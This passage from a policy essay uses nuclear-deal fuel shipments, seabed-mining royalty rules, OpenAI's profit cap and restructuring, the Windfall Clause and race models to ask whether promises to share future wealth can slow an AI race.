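North Korea received the fuel oil before the main reward. Power stations burning 500,000 tons of it could produce about 200 megawatts around the clock, close to what North Korea's three graphite reactors might have produced if it had completed them all. Two were still under construction, and Miller notes that satellite images later showed no power lines connecting the reactors to the grid. The oil therefore gave North Korea energy it had probably never had.

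The less North Korea trusted the promise of reactors, the more of the deal's value came from the oil. The two new reactors could have produced about eight times as much electricity each year as the oil. Suppose the reactors started after nine years and ran for thirty, and North Korea had an annual discount factor of 0.9. If it was sure it would receive them, the nine years of oil would make up about 17% of the energy's present value. If it thought the chance was one in four, the oil's share would rise to 45%. This comparison ignores the political value of the reactors and the difficulty of connecting them to a weak grid.

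The yearly oil shipments worked like the instalments in a staged AI agreement, because North Korea could end the freeze if they stopped. But the Agreed Framework had no smaller penalty than stopping the oil if North Korea cheated on uranium. When KEDO stopped the shipments, North Korea restarted plutonium production, so the United States lost the freeze, which had still been working. Continuing the shipments would have preserved the freeze for longer, but it would also have rewarded North Korea while it developed another way to make a bomb.

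The freeze kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years. It also placed about 8,000 used fuel rods under IAEA monitoring, which stopped North Korea from extracting their plutonium. North Korea kept the plutonium it had extracted earlier, which American intelligence agencies thought was probably enough for at least one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the deal collapsed, North Korea extracted enough plutonium from the stored rods for several more bombs.

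North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. Lawrence's estimate of their capacity implies that five years of full production would have yielded enough plutonium for about 150 bombs, although North Korea's failing economy might have delayed their completion even without the freeze. The reactors deteriorated so badly during the freeze that a North Korean official later described them as scrap metal. That damage remained after the agreement ended, whereas the smaller reactor was running again within about three months of KEDO's decision to stop the oil shipments.

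The new light-water reactors might have discouraged North Korea from returning to making plutonium, because it would have needed foreign fuel to run them. But North Korea never came to depend on that fuel, since the oil deliveries stopped and it expelled the inspectors years before either reactor could have started.

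## Deep-seabed mining: rules for sharing wealth that has not yet been produced

Governments began writing rules for sharing the wealth from deep-seabed mining before the industry existed. They agreed on the principle in 1970, and nobody has yet opened a commercial mine on the international seabed. Power reactors, by contrast, already existed when the nuclear powers promised to help other countries build them.

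Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized rocks that lie more than 4,000 metres down and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They are particularly concentrated in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) cites an official American estimate of 21 billion tonnes of nodules there.

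### The expected riches and the 1970 declaration

In November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the seabed held enough nickel for 150,000 years at 1960 rates of consumption and enough copper for 6,000. He warned that countries with the necessary technology would take the seabed for themselves unless it was put under international control. He estimated that an international agency could soon have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries. For this estimate, he assumed that national control would end close to shore, which would have left a good deal of offshore oil in the area under international control.

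The UN General Assembly first tried to restrain mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction before any country had started. Its *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) included a resolution that nobody should exploit the area until an international system was in place, which passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) made the area the "common heritage of mankind" and passed with 108 votes in favour, none against and 14 abstentions. The declaration set no payments and did not settle where the common area began.

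By 1982 negotiators had settled that question in favour of coastal states, which gained control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, and further out on some continental shelves. Most of the accessible offshore oil and gas lay within these areas, so the common heritage consisted largely of minerals that nobody could yet mine at a profit.

The United States voted for the declaration, although its companies were among the most likely to mine the seabed. In May 1970, President Nixon had proposed that countries treat seabed resources as a common heritage and pay substantial royalties, mainly to help poorer countries. His government also had a more immediate aim. Coastal states were claiming wider stretches of sea, and the US Navy wanted its ships to keep passing through them. Offering a share of distant mineral wealth in return required the United States to give up little.

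### Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention

Governments negotiated the details from 1973 to 1982 and put them in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* forbids states from claiming any part of the international seabed, which the Convention calls the Area. An International Seabed Authority would control mining on behalf of mankind and share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

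The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and member countries would help pay for its first mine. The International Seabed Authority's (2022) study of the Enterprise goes back to a 1968 request for a report on suitable "international machinery". Developing countries wanted to take part in the industry themselves, because a country that only collects royalties learns little about mining and depends on the miners to report their output honestly.

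The United Nations (1982) set out the terms for private and state miners in an annex to the Convention. An applicant had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries. Because the applicant didn't know which half it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly. The applicant also had to offer its technology to the Enterprise on reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy anything equivalent on the open market. This duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

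A miner could pay in one of two ways. The simpler was a charge of 5% of the value of the processed metal for ten years and 12% after that. The other combined a lower charge with a share of mining profits that rose from 35% to as much as 70% as the return on investment grew, so the Authority would have received a larger fraction of the profits from an unexpectedly rich mine.

Under the simpler option, a mine that sold $500 million worth of metal a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. To raise the $5 billion a year that Pardo had promised, the Authority would have needed more than 80 such mines paying the higher rate, and their output would probably have driven down the price of the metals.

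### Why the United States refused

The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on seabed output and a governing Council that he thought gave the United States too little influence. A later conference could also change the mining rules by a three-quarters majority and bind countries that disagreed. Under the Convention, an American company would have had to survey a site for a competitor and sell equipment to that competitor, and the US government would have helped pay for the competitor's first mine.

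By then the United States could get much of what it wanted without offering to share the wealth from seabed minerals. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would respect the Convention's rules on navigation as long as other countries did the same, and its navy kept most of the freedom of movement that Nixon had sought.

The United States also had its own mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress intended it as an interim measure until an international treaty regulated mining, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Under the law, miners would pay a tax of 0.75% of the metal's value, and the money would be held in a trust fund to be shared if the United States joined a treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined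 anything.

### What the 1994 agreement removed

The refusal left the Authority without the countries that had most of the money and technology. Metal prices had also fallen, and mining looked further away than it had in the 1970s. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks on changing Part XI. The talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

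| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member countries help to pay for it | They owe nothing, and the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must offer it to the Enterprise if the market does not | The Enterprise looks for it on the market or through joint ventures |
| Payments | 5% rising to 12% of metal value, or a lower charge plus a share of profits | The Authority sets rates later, within the range for mining on land |
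| Output | The Authority limits it to protect producers on land | No limits, but a fund helps developing countries that lose exports |
| Later changes | A conference could impose them on countries that disagreed | That power disappears |

The agreement also divided the Council's 36 members into four voting groups. Three of the groups have only four members each, so three countries in any one of them can block a decision by voting together. One seat is reserved for the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, if it wants the seat. That country is the United States, which signed the agreement but never joined because the Senate has not approved the Convention.

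The common heritage principle, the ban on national claims and the reservation of half of each site all survived. Most industrial countries then joined the Convention. Developing countries had given up the most valuable parts of their share, but few of these would have been worth much if no miner used the system.

### The unfinished mining code

The Authority still has to finish the mining code, the regulations that will set royalties and environmental standards. Under the 1994 agreement, a country whose company wants to mine can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. After that, the Council must consider an application even if the rules are incomplete.

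Nauru made this demand in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The subsidiary was exploring parts of the seabed that earlier applicants had set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries. Nauru could expect payments from any mining, but a rule meant to give poorer countries their own mines had also helped a foreign company obtain a site.

The two years passed without a code. The law firm Perkins Coie's review, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), found that the Authority still had no mining regulations in January 2026. The Authority had not authorised any commercial mining by the end of September.

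One of the main disputes is over royalties. An option under discussion from 2019 would have charged 2% of metal value in the early years and 6% later, at most half the 1982 rates. At 6%, a mine selling metal worth $2 billion a year would pay $120 million. If the Authority divided this equally among 170 countries, each would receive about $700,000. African governments have argued for much higher payments.

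Some countries would now rather forgo the wealth than damage the ocean floor. More than 30 support suspending deep-sea mining, according to UA.News' *US court rules seabed lease plan unlawful*, which relays a BBC report. Pardo and later negotiators had worried mainly about who would receive the money.

### American permits outside the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law. The Metals Company applied that month to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company's new application covered about 65,000 square kilometres. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reported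 that the company expected a final decision by the end of March 2027.

NOAA has moved more slowly than the company hoped. It planned to decide by the end of October whether to certify the combined application, then moved the date to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion article that favours the project. Certification would only start the environmental review. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, from a pro-mining newsletter, quotes a NOAA official promising a first commercial permit within a year. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that a second company passed an early stage in June. Conservation groups are suing NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application without releasing the documents behind it.

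China said Trump's order violated international law. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether companies holding its contracts were breaking their obligations. The American government holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, open to any country that hasn't given it up by treaty. Its critics reply that almost every country has accepted the common heritage principle for decades, so it now also binds countries that haven't joined the treaty.

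Estimates of the value of seabed metals are still enormous. Promoters of The Metals Company's project cite $16 trillion, which PJ Media traces to a 2019 estimate for metals across the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone. That figure leaves out the cost of lifting the nodules and separating the metals. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that in an actual sale in November, a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed in American waters, or about 19 cents an acre. Exploration rights in a different part of the ocean should cost far less than proven metal, but the price doesn't suggest that bidders expected large profits soon.

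### Does distance make agreement easier?

One argument for agreeing early on how to divide future wealth is that nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose two countries can split a deposit worth 100 equally or compete for all of it, and each measures the value of money by its square root, so extra money matters less to a richer country. Sharing is worth √50, or 7.07, to each. Competing is worth 10 times a country's chance of winning. A country will share if it thinks its chance is below 71%. If it thinks its chance is 80%, it will accept no less than 64 of the 100.

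The votes of 1969 and 1970 support the argument less than they seem to, because governments already had a fairly good idea of who would win. They knew which countries had the ships and the capital, and copper exporters such as Zambia knew that a new source of copper could hurt them. They were mostly uncertain about when mining would begin and how much it would earn. The declaration probably won such wide support because it was vague and did not require governments to give anything up at the time.

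A long delay can also help by making a government more willing to promise a share of future wealth. To a government with an annual discount factor of 0.9, giving up 50 in twenty-five years is equivalent to giving up about 3.6 today. It should make the promise in return for any immediate benefit worth more than that, such as support for its navy's right of passage. But if the other government is equally impatient, it will also value the promised 50 at only 3.6 and is unlikely to give up much in return. A share this distant would therefore be a poor reason to slow down in an AI race.

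### Are early rules rewritten when the gains come near?

The same arithmetic explains why an early promise can fail later. By the time the payment is five years away, its cost to the government has risen from 3.6 to about 30, and the government may already have what it wanted in return. Early commitments by AI firms to share their profits could become harder to keep for the same reason.

The American refusal in 1982 fits this account fairly well. The 1980 law allowed commercial mining from 1988, so companies could imagine paying the Convention's charges within a decade. But a new president with different views about markets had also taken office, and he might have rejected the same terms even if mining had been fifty years away.

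Governments rewrote the rules in the 1994 agreement even though the gains had moved further off, and the agreement mentions the "prolonged delay" in commercial mining. Developing countries made concessions because the International Seabed Authority needed industrial countries more than they needed it. This suggests that early rules are vulnerable whenever the countries able to produce the wealth can do without those rules, whether the wealth is near or not.

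Trump issued his order when mining again looked close and his administration wanted a supply of metals that didn't depend on China. The United States had never joined the treaty, so it wasn't breaking a promise. The order is therefore better evidence that a sharing agreement can fail to bind the country most able to ignore it than that countries abandon their commitments as profits get closer.

Waiting to write the rules hasn't worked better. The Moon Agreement of 1979 also declares a common heritage, but it postpones setting up a system for sharing the Moon's resources until mining them is "about to become feasible". Only 17 countries belong to it, not including the United States, Russia or China. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own the resources they extract in space.

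Seabed mining should be an easier case than AI, because a country that mined all the nickel in the Pacific would not gain the power to disarm its rivals. It would also need other countries' help. The Metals Company is looking at processing plants overseas, and the Convention forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. A member country with a suitable plant, such as Japan, could refuse to accept the nodules, though it would lose some business and a new source of metal.

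## Promises by AI firms to share a windfall: OpenAI's profit cap and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI promised to share the wealth from advanced AI long before it had any, much as governments divided up seabed minerals in advance. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that work largely on their own and do most economically valuable work better than people. It later promised to help any careful rival that was about to build AGI first, and to limit how much its investors could earn.

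### The pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. When it created a for-profit company the following year, OpenAI (2019) added that it would merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing.

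OpenAI clearly intended this pledge to reduce racing. A leading project that trusted the pledge would have one less rival to fear and could spend longer on safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether that project was careful enough and close enough to success, and its staff may not judge a longtime competitor generously. The pledge would also achieve little if other companies kept racing.

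It is unclear whether the pledge still stands. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left it out of a new set of principles in April 2026, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the company has agreed with California to keep publishing it. The trigger may no longer be far off if the Metaculus forecasters are right to expect "weakly general" AI in 2028, though that is a lower standard than OpenAI's.

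### How the cap divided returns

OpenAI created the for-profit company because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could earn up to $1 billion:

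| Profits due on the investment without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $199 billion |

The cap made no difference if OpenAI was merely very successful, but it gave the nonprofit almost everything if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich.

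In principle, a cap could weaken the incentive to race, because an investor who has reached the limit gains nothing more when the company beats a rival. But the first investors' limit was 100 times their investment, so high that they still stood to gain if OpenAI won. OpenAI presented the cap as a way to raise money while ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. The cap was therefore meant to distribute gains, and the money it helped raise made OpenAI a stronger competitor.

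### From capped returns to ordinary shares

Later investors had different limits. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) explains that each type of investor had a claim on different parts of the company's future profits. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the round with the 100-times cap. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. Microsoft invested about $13 billion through early 2023 and aimed for a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

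The forum post also relays press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. The increase would have let investors keep much more of any wealth that arrived late. If an investor's limit was eight times its investment in 2025, it would be about 20 times by 2030, and most of a hundredfold return would go to the nonprofit. By 2045 the limit would be about 307 times, and the investor would keep all of the same return.

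In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the capped returns with ordinary shares. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. This is a weak argument for removing the cap, because if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the cap should cost investors little.

OpenAI had a better argument about raising money. Its lawyers told California in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that Meta and Google each planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI that year. They said many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because of its unusual structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Competition during the transition had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money while keeping a promise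 about later wealth.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares but sees no need to remove the caps on money already invested, because investors who bought in when the company was worth less than $200 billion would hardly ask for a refund when it was worth $500 billion. The lawyers' letter partly answers this, since the conditions gave recent investors some bargaining power, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit should have given up so much to earlier ones.

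### What the nonprofit gave up and received

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reported that Microsoft's caps disappeared. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI describes the extra amount only as "significant".

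Whether the foundation lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The blogger cites an estimate by Levine that the old caps would have allowed investors about $272 billion in total. Suppose investors had received the first $272 billion of profits and the nonprofit everything after that. Leaving out the possible extra shares, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit under the old caps | Foundation with 26% | Gain or loss |
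|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion | Gains $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | Loses $98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | Loses $468 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Loses $7.1 trillion |

The foundation does better with shares than under the cap if total profits stay below about $368 billion. It does far worse if OpenAI produces anything like abundance, the outcome the cap was designed for. But if the caps really had risen by 20% a year, $272 billion would have become about $1.7 trillion after ten years, and the foundation would have done better with shares at any total below about $2.3 trillion.

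Critics give the most weight to large outcomes. thezvi estimates the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a case for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, speaks of tens or hundreds of billions.

The defence of shares is that they pay sooner and more surely. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. A charity that doubts OpenAI will ever earn trillions should prefer shares, which it can sell, to a claim on profits that may never exist. The shares have also risen in value. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would make the foundation's original holding worth about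 $190 billion if only that round had diluted it (OpenAI, 2026).

So far the foundation has given away only a small part of this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the foundation's wealth existed on paper and that it had made a round of grants worth $40.5 million. The news site Claw Times later reported that the foundation had pledged at least $1 billion within a year. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring.

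The new structure distributes some gains earlier, but it does not discourage racing. Investors now profit from every additional dollar that OpenAI earns by staying ahead of its rivals.

### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes, that means all of humanity. OpenAI had first planned to remove the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped this idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and it accepted several conditions in return for their not objecting to the new structure:

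- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

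Neither state made OpenAI restore the cap. Their conditions could still affect the race more than the cap did, because a committee that ignores profits could hold a model back even when a rival was close behind. But the committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, so OpenAI might keep training more capable models while a release is on hold.

The committee's independence is also in doubt because most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The Markup (2025) reported that he had estimated this control to be worth at least $30 billion in 2024, when OpenAI planned to end it.

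Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, tried to enforce OpenAI's promises in court. NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that he wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and that Musk said he would appeal. If a wealthy donor found it this hard to enforce the promises, a farmer in Kenya has little hope of claiming her share of what OpenAI promised to humanity. A foreign government deciding whether to hold back its own AI companies could not rely on the promise either.

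### A promise tied to world output

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more formal commitment that any AI company could make. The company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any windfall, meaning profits so large that only AI breakthroughs that transformed the economy could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and some of it would help repair harm caused by the AI.

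Under the proposal, the rate of donation rises with a company's profits as a share of world output, much as income tax rates rise with income. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company promises to donate nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. OpenAI would owe nothing, because donations would begin at $120 billion of profit and even its annual revenue is below that. A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $1.8 trillion, for a total of about $371 billion, or 12% of its profits.

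Because the clause ties its thresholds to world output, they would increase as output rose. If output grew a thousandfold, the company could earn as much as today's entire world economy before it had to give anything away. Fixing the thresholds in today's money would avoid this.

The clause would be a contract, perhaps with a charity that could sue if the company failed to pay. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes it as a middle way between existing approaches, because taxes may not be enough if a few AI laboratories earn monopoly profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company law should allow such a promise, because directors have wide freedom to give to charity and a company may benefit from the goodwill.

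As with seabed minerals, an early promise costs little and is worth little to its intended recipients. If a company sees a 1% chance of owing $371 billion in twenty years and has an annual discount factor of 0.9, the promise costs it about $450 million today. If the chance rises to 25% and the payment is five years away, the cost is about $55 billion. OpenAI's cap followed a similar course. It helped the company raise money in 2019 but had become an obstacle to raising more by 2025.

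No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's cap was the closest thing to one.

### Avoiding payment

A company that had signed the Windfall Clause could try to keep its reported profits low by spending the money on new data centres, paying its staff more, or moving its best models to a subsidiary that had never signed. A careful contract could cover subsidiaries and count growth in the company's value as well as its profits, although these terms would lead to more legal disputes. A company that earned a tenth of world output might also have enough political influence to get the law changed.

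OpenAI didn't need any of these methods to remove its profit cap, because the people with the power to change the cap agreed to do so. A windfall clause would therefore need a recipient that can refuse to renegotiate, and a nonprofit that shares most of its directors with the company would find it hard to refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to distribute gains, but it could also weaken a race by making it less profitable to win. In Gan's model, competition for the winner's prize adds 7.5% to the hazard reduction a lab requires before it will accept a month's delay. If every lab promised half of that prize to outsiders, the addition would fall to 5%. If the labs agreed to divide the same half equally among themselves, it would fall to 3.75%, because a lab that lost would then receive something. Both results assume the labs want money, whereas a founder who mainly wants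 to control the technology would give up little by signing.

### Public wealth funds and donated shares

A government can avoid relying on a company's later generosity by owning part of the company from the start. Alaska's public wealth fund invests oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2021 Altman proposed a similar fund for the United States, to which large companies would contribute 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, or $35 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. In October 2025 Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly.

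Such a fund would distribute gains within one country. If it held shares in all the leading American companies, Americans would have less reason to care which of them won. But it might make competition with China worse, because the American government would lose money by slowing down companies it partly owned, and Chinese citizens would receive nothing.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. This reduces what they can personally gain from winning the AI race, but they will still choose where the money goes, and Anthropic's other shareholders have promised nothing. The pledge doesn't require Anthropic to slow down, and a founder who plans to spend a fortune on curing diseases may feel more justified in racing to earn it.

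## Gains that arrive during the transition: AI services and the chip trade

Pledged fortunes and public wealth funds pay out fully only once AI companies have become very rich, but many people already find AI useful. Someone who expects abundance to calm the race could therefore reply that the timing gap is smaller than it looks, because rivals could receive interim gains, meaning benefits that arrive before abundance does. A trailing country might get cheap AI services this year and more computing power the next, much as North Korea received fuel oil while it waited for its reactors.

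### Paying in instalments

Regular payments give the leader a reason to keep its word. Suppose each year's instalment costs the leader 10, and the trailing party's restraint is worth 15 to the leader. Skipping a payment would save the leader 10 now, but the restraint would then end, and the leader would lose a net gain of 5 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 45 today, so the leader is better off paying.

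If the leader expects to need the deal for only two more years, however, the later gains are worth about 8.6, and it does better to keep the 10. An uncertain end date also reduces the value of the later gains. If there is a 10% chance each year that the leader becomes too strong to need its rival's restraint, they are worth about 21, and the leader still does better to give up the 10. If the chance is 30%, they are worth 8.5, and the leader does better to keep the 10. Instalments can therefore sustain a deal early in the transition, but they become less effective as transformative AI gets close.

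Each transfer also gives the trailing party evidence about whether the leader is sincere. Suppose the trailing party initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is sincere, and that a sincere leader always makes the transfer. A leader that planned to cheat later might still make a transfer that gave up little 80% of the time, to keep its rival quiet. Receiving one would raise the trailing party's estimate only to 56%. If such a leader would make a transfer that gave up more just 20% of the time, receiving that instead would raise the estimate to 83%. The transfers a leader is most reluctant to make, such as advanced chips, therefore build the most trust.

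### When one side grows faster

A country can use AI to build better AI, more factories or a larger army, whereas North Korea burned its oil. If one side builds these faster than the other, the interim gains shift power towards it. Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's is about nine times what it was at the start [(2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3].

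The essay introduces *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In an introduction to a podcast about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say that even under its slowdown the economy would roughly double every year, which is growth of about 100%.

China would be about a thousand times richer in this example, which is the standard picture of abundance. But if the two economies had started equal, China's share of their combined output would have fallen from 50% to less than 10%. To match an American military budget of 2% of output, China would have to spend nearly 19% of its own output. The gap would open quickly, with the American economy almost twice as large as China's after three years.

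In more modest forecasts, the gap opens more slowly. In RAND's simulation of growth from 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraced AI agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. RAND says this would make the first economy nearly four times larger by 2045, although a steady 3.8-point difference would only about double its relative size. Even a doubling would give a government reason to worry about holding back when others don't.

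Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about how much such gaps matter, in what became known as the relative gains debate. Joseph Grieco held in 1988 that states often turn down profitable deals because a partner might gain more. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the difference. If a sale of chips is worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China, its value to the United States is 10 − 20k. The United States should refuse if k is above 0.5.

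Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry fades when there are many states. Suppose ten equal countries each compare themselves with all the others, and two of them make the same deal. The first falls 20 behind its partner but moves 10 ahead of each of the other eight, so on average it gains relative to the others. This does little to ease the worry in AI, where Astral Codex Ten describes every country except the United States and China as unable to do much.

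Robert Powell argued the same year that states needn't care about relative gains for their own sake. A rival's larger gain matters when the rival could later use it to attack with acceptable losses. If war would ruin both sides whatever the balance between them, they can cooperate even when one gains more. On this view, China could tolerate a ninefold gap as long as it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, but not if the larger economy had produced a defence against them. The governments in AI 2040 supplement deterrence by restricting AI-assisted growth to special zones that they all monitor.

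### Short races and long ones

Whether gains along the way make developers more careful also depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Two developers share a market benefit of 4 in each round, and the first to complete the last round wins a prize of 10,000. A careful developer pays 1 per round for safety. A reckless one skips that payment and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be found out in any round and earn nothing from that round.

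The model then follows a population of 100 developers who tend to adopt the strategy of whoever is doing well. Some are always careful, some are always reckless, and others start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 for each round, 25 times the market benefit, so the market hardly matters. Measured as a fraction of the prize per round, with p as the risk of disaster, the expected payoffs are:

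| | Against a careful developer | Against a reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reckless | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Two careful developers do better than two reckless ones if p is above 33%. But careful behaviour spreads through the population only if its two payoffs add up to more than the two reckless payoffs, which requires p to be above 78%. Between these limits, developers race recklessly even though they would all be better off being careful. Copying the opponent's last move doesn't help, because by the time a developer responds, its rival is ahead and will take the whole prize.

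*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up, uses the same limits with larger speed advantages. If recklessness makes a developer five times as fast, careful behaviour spreads only if the risk of disaster is above 93%.

In a race of a million rounds, by contrast, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers earn mainly from the market. If a reckless developer has a 10% chance of being found out in each round, the model's formulas imply that always being careful beats always being reckless once the disaster risk passes about 56%. Copying the opponent's last move beats constant recklessness at risks above about 25%. The 25% figure is too low, because the formula leaves out the copying developer's own risk of disaster when it behaves recklessly in return. Including that risk would raise the threshold to about 50%.

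With these numbers, the two regimes meet at 2,500 rounds, where a round's share of the prize equals the market benefit. If abundance made the prize a thousand times larger, they would meet at 2.5 million rounds. Market earnings would then no longer encourage care in races of between 2,500 and 2.5 million rounds, unless those earnings also grew a thousandfold. The effect of interim gains therefore depends on their size relative to the final prize, which is enormous under the argument from abundance.

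Han and colleagues also warn against slowing everyone down. When disasters are unlikely and the prize is far off, developers in their model can be more careful than is good for them, and the best policy is to encourage risk. But the model counts only the developers' own payoffs, so it leaves out harm to the public. It also keeps each developer's speed fixed, whereas an AI company can spend this year's revenue on next year's computing power. Because of this reinvestment, interim gains would do less to ease the pressure to race than the model suggests.

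### Who benefits from AI today

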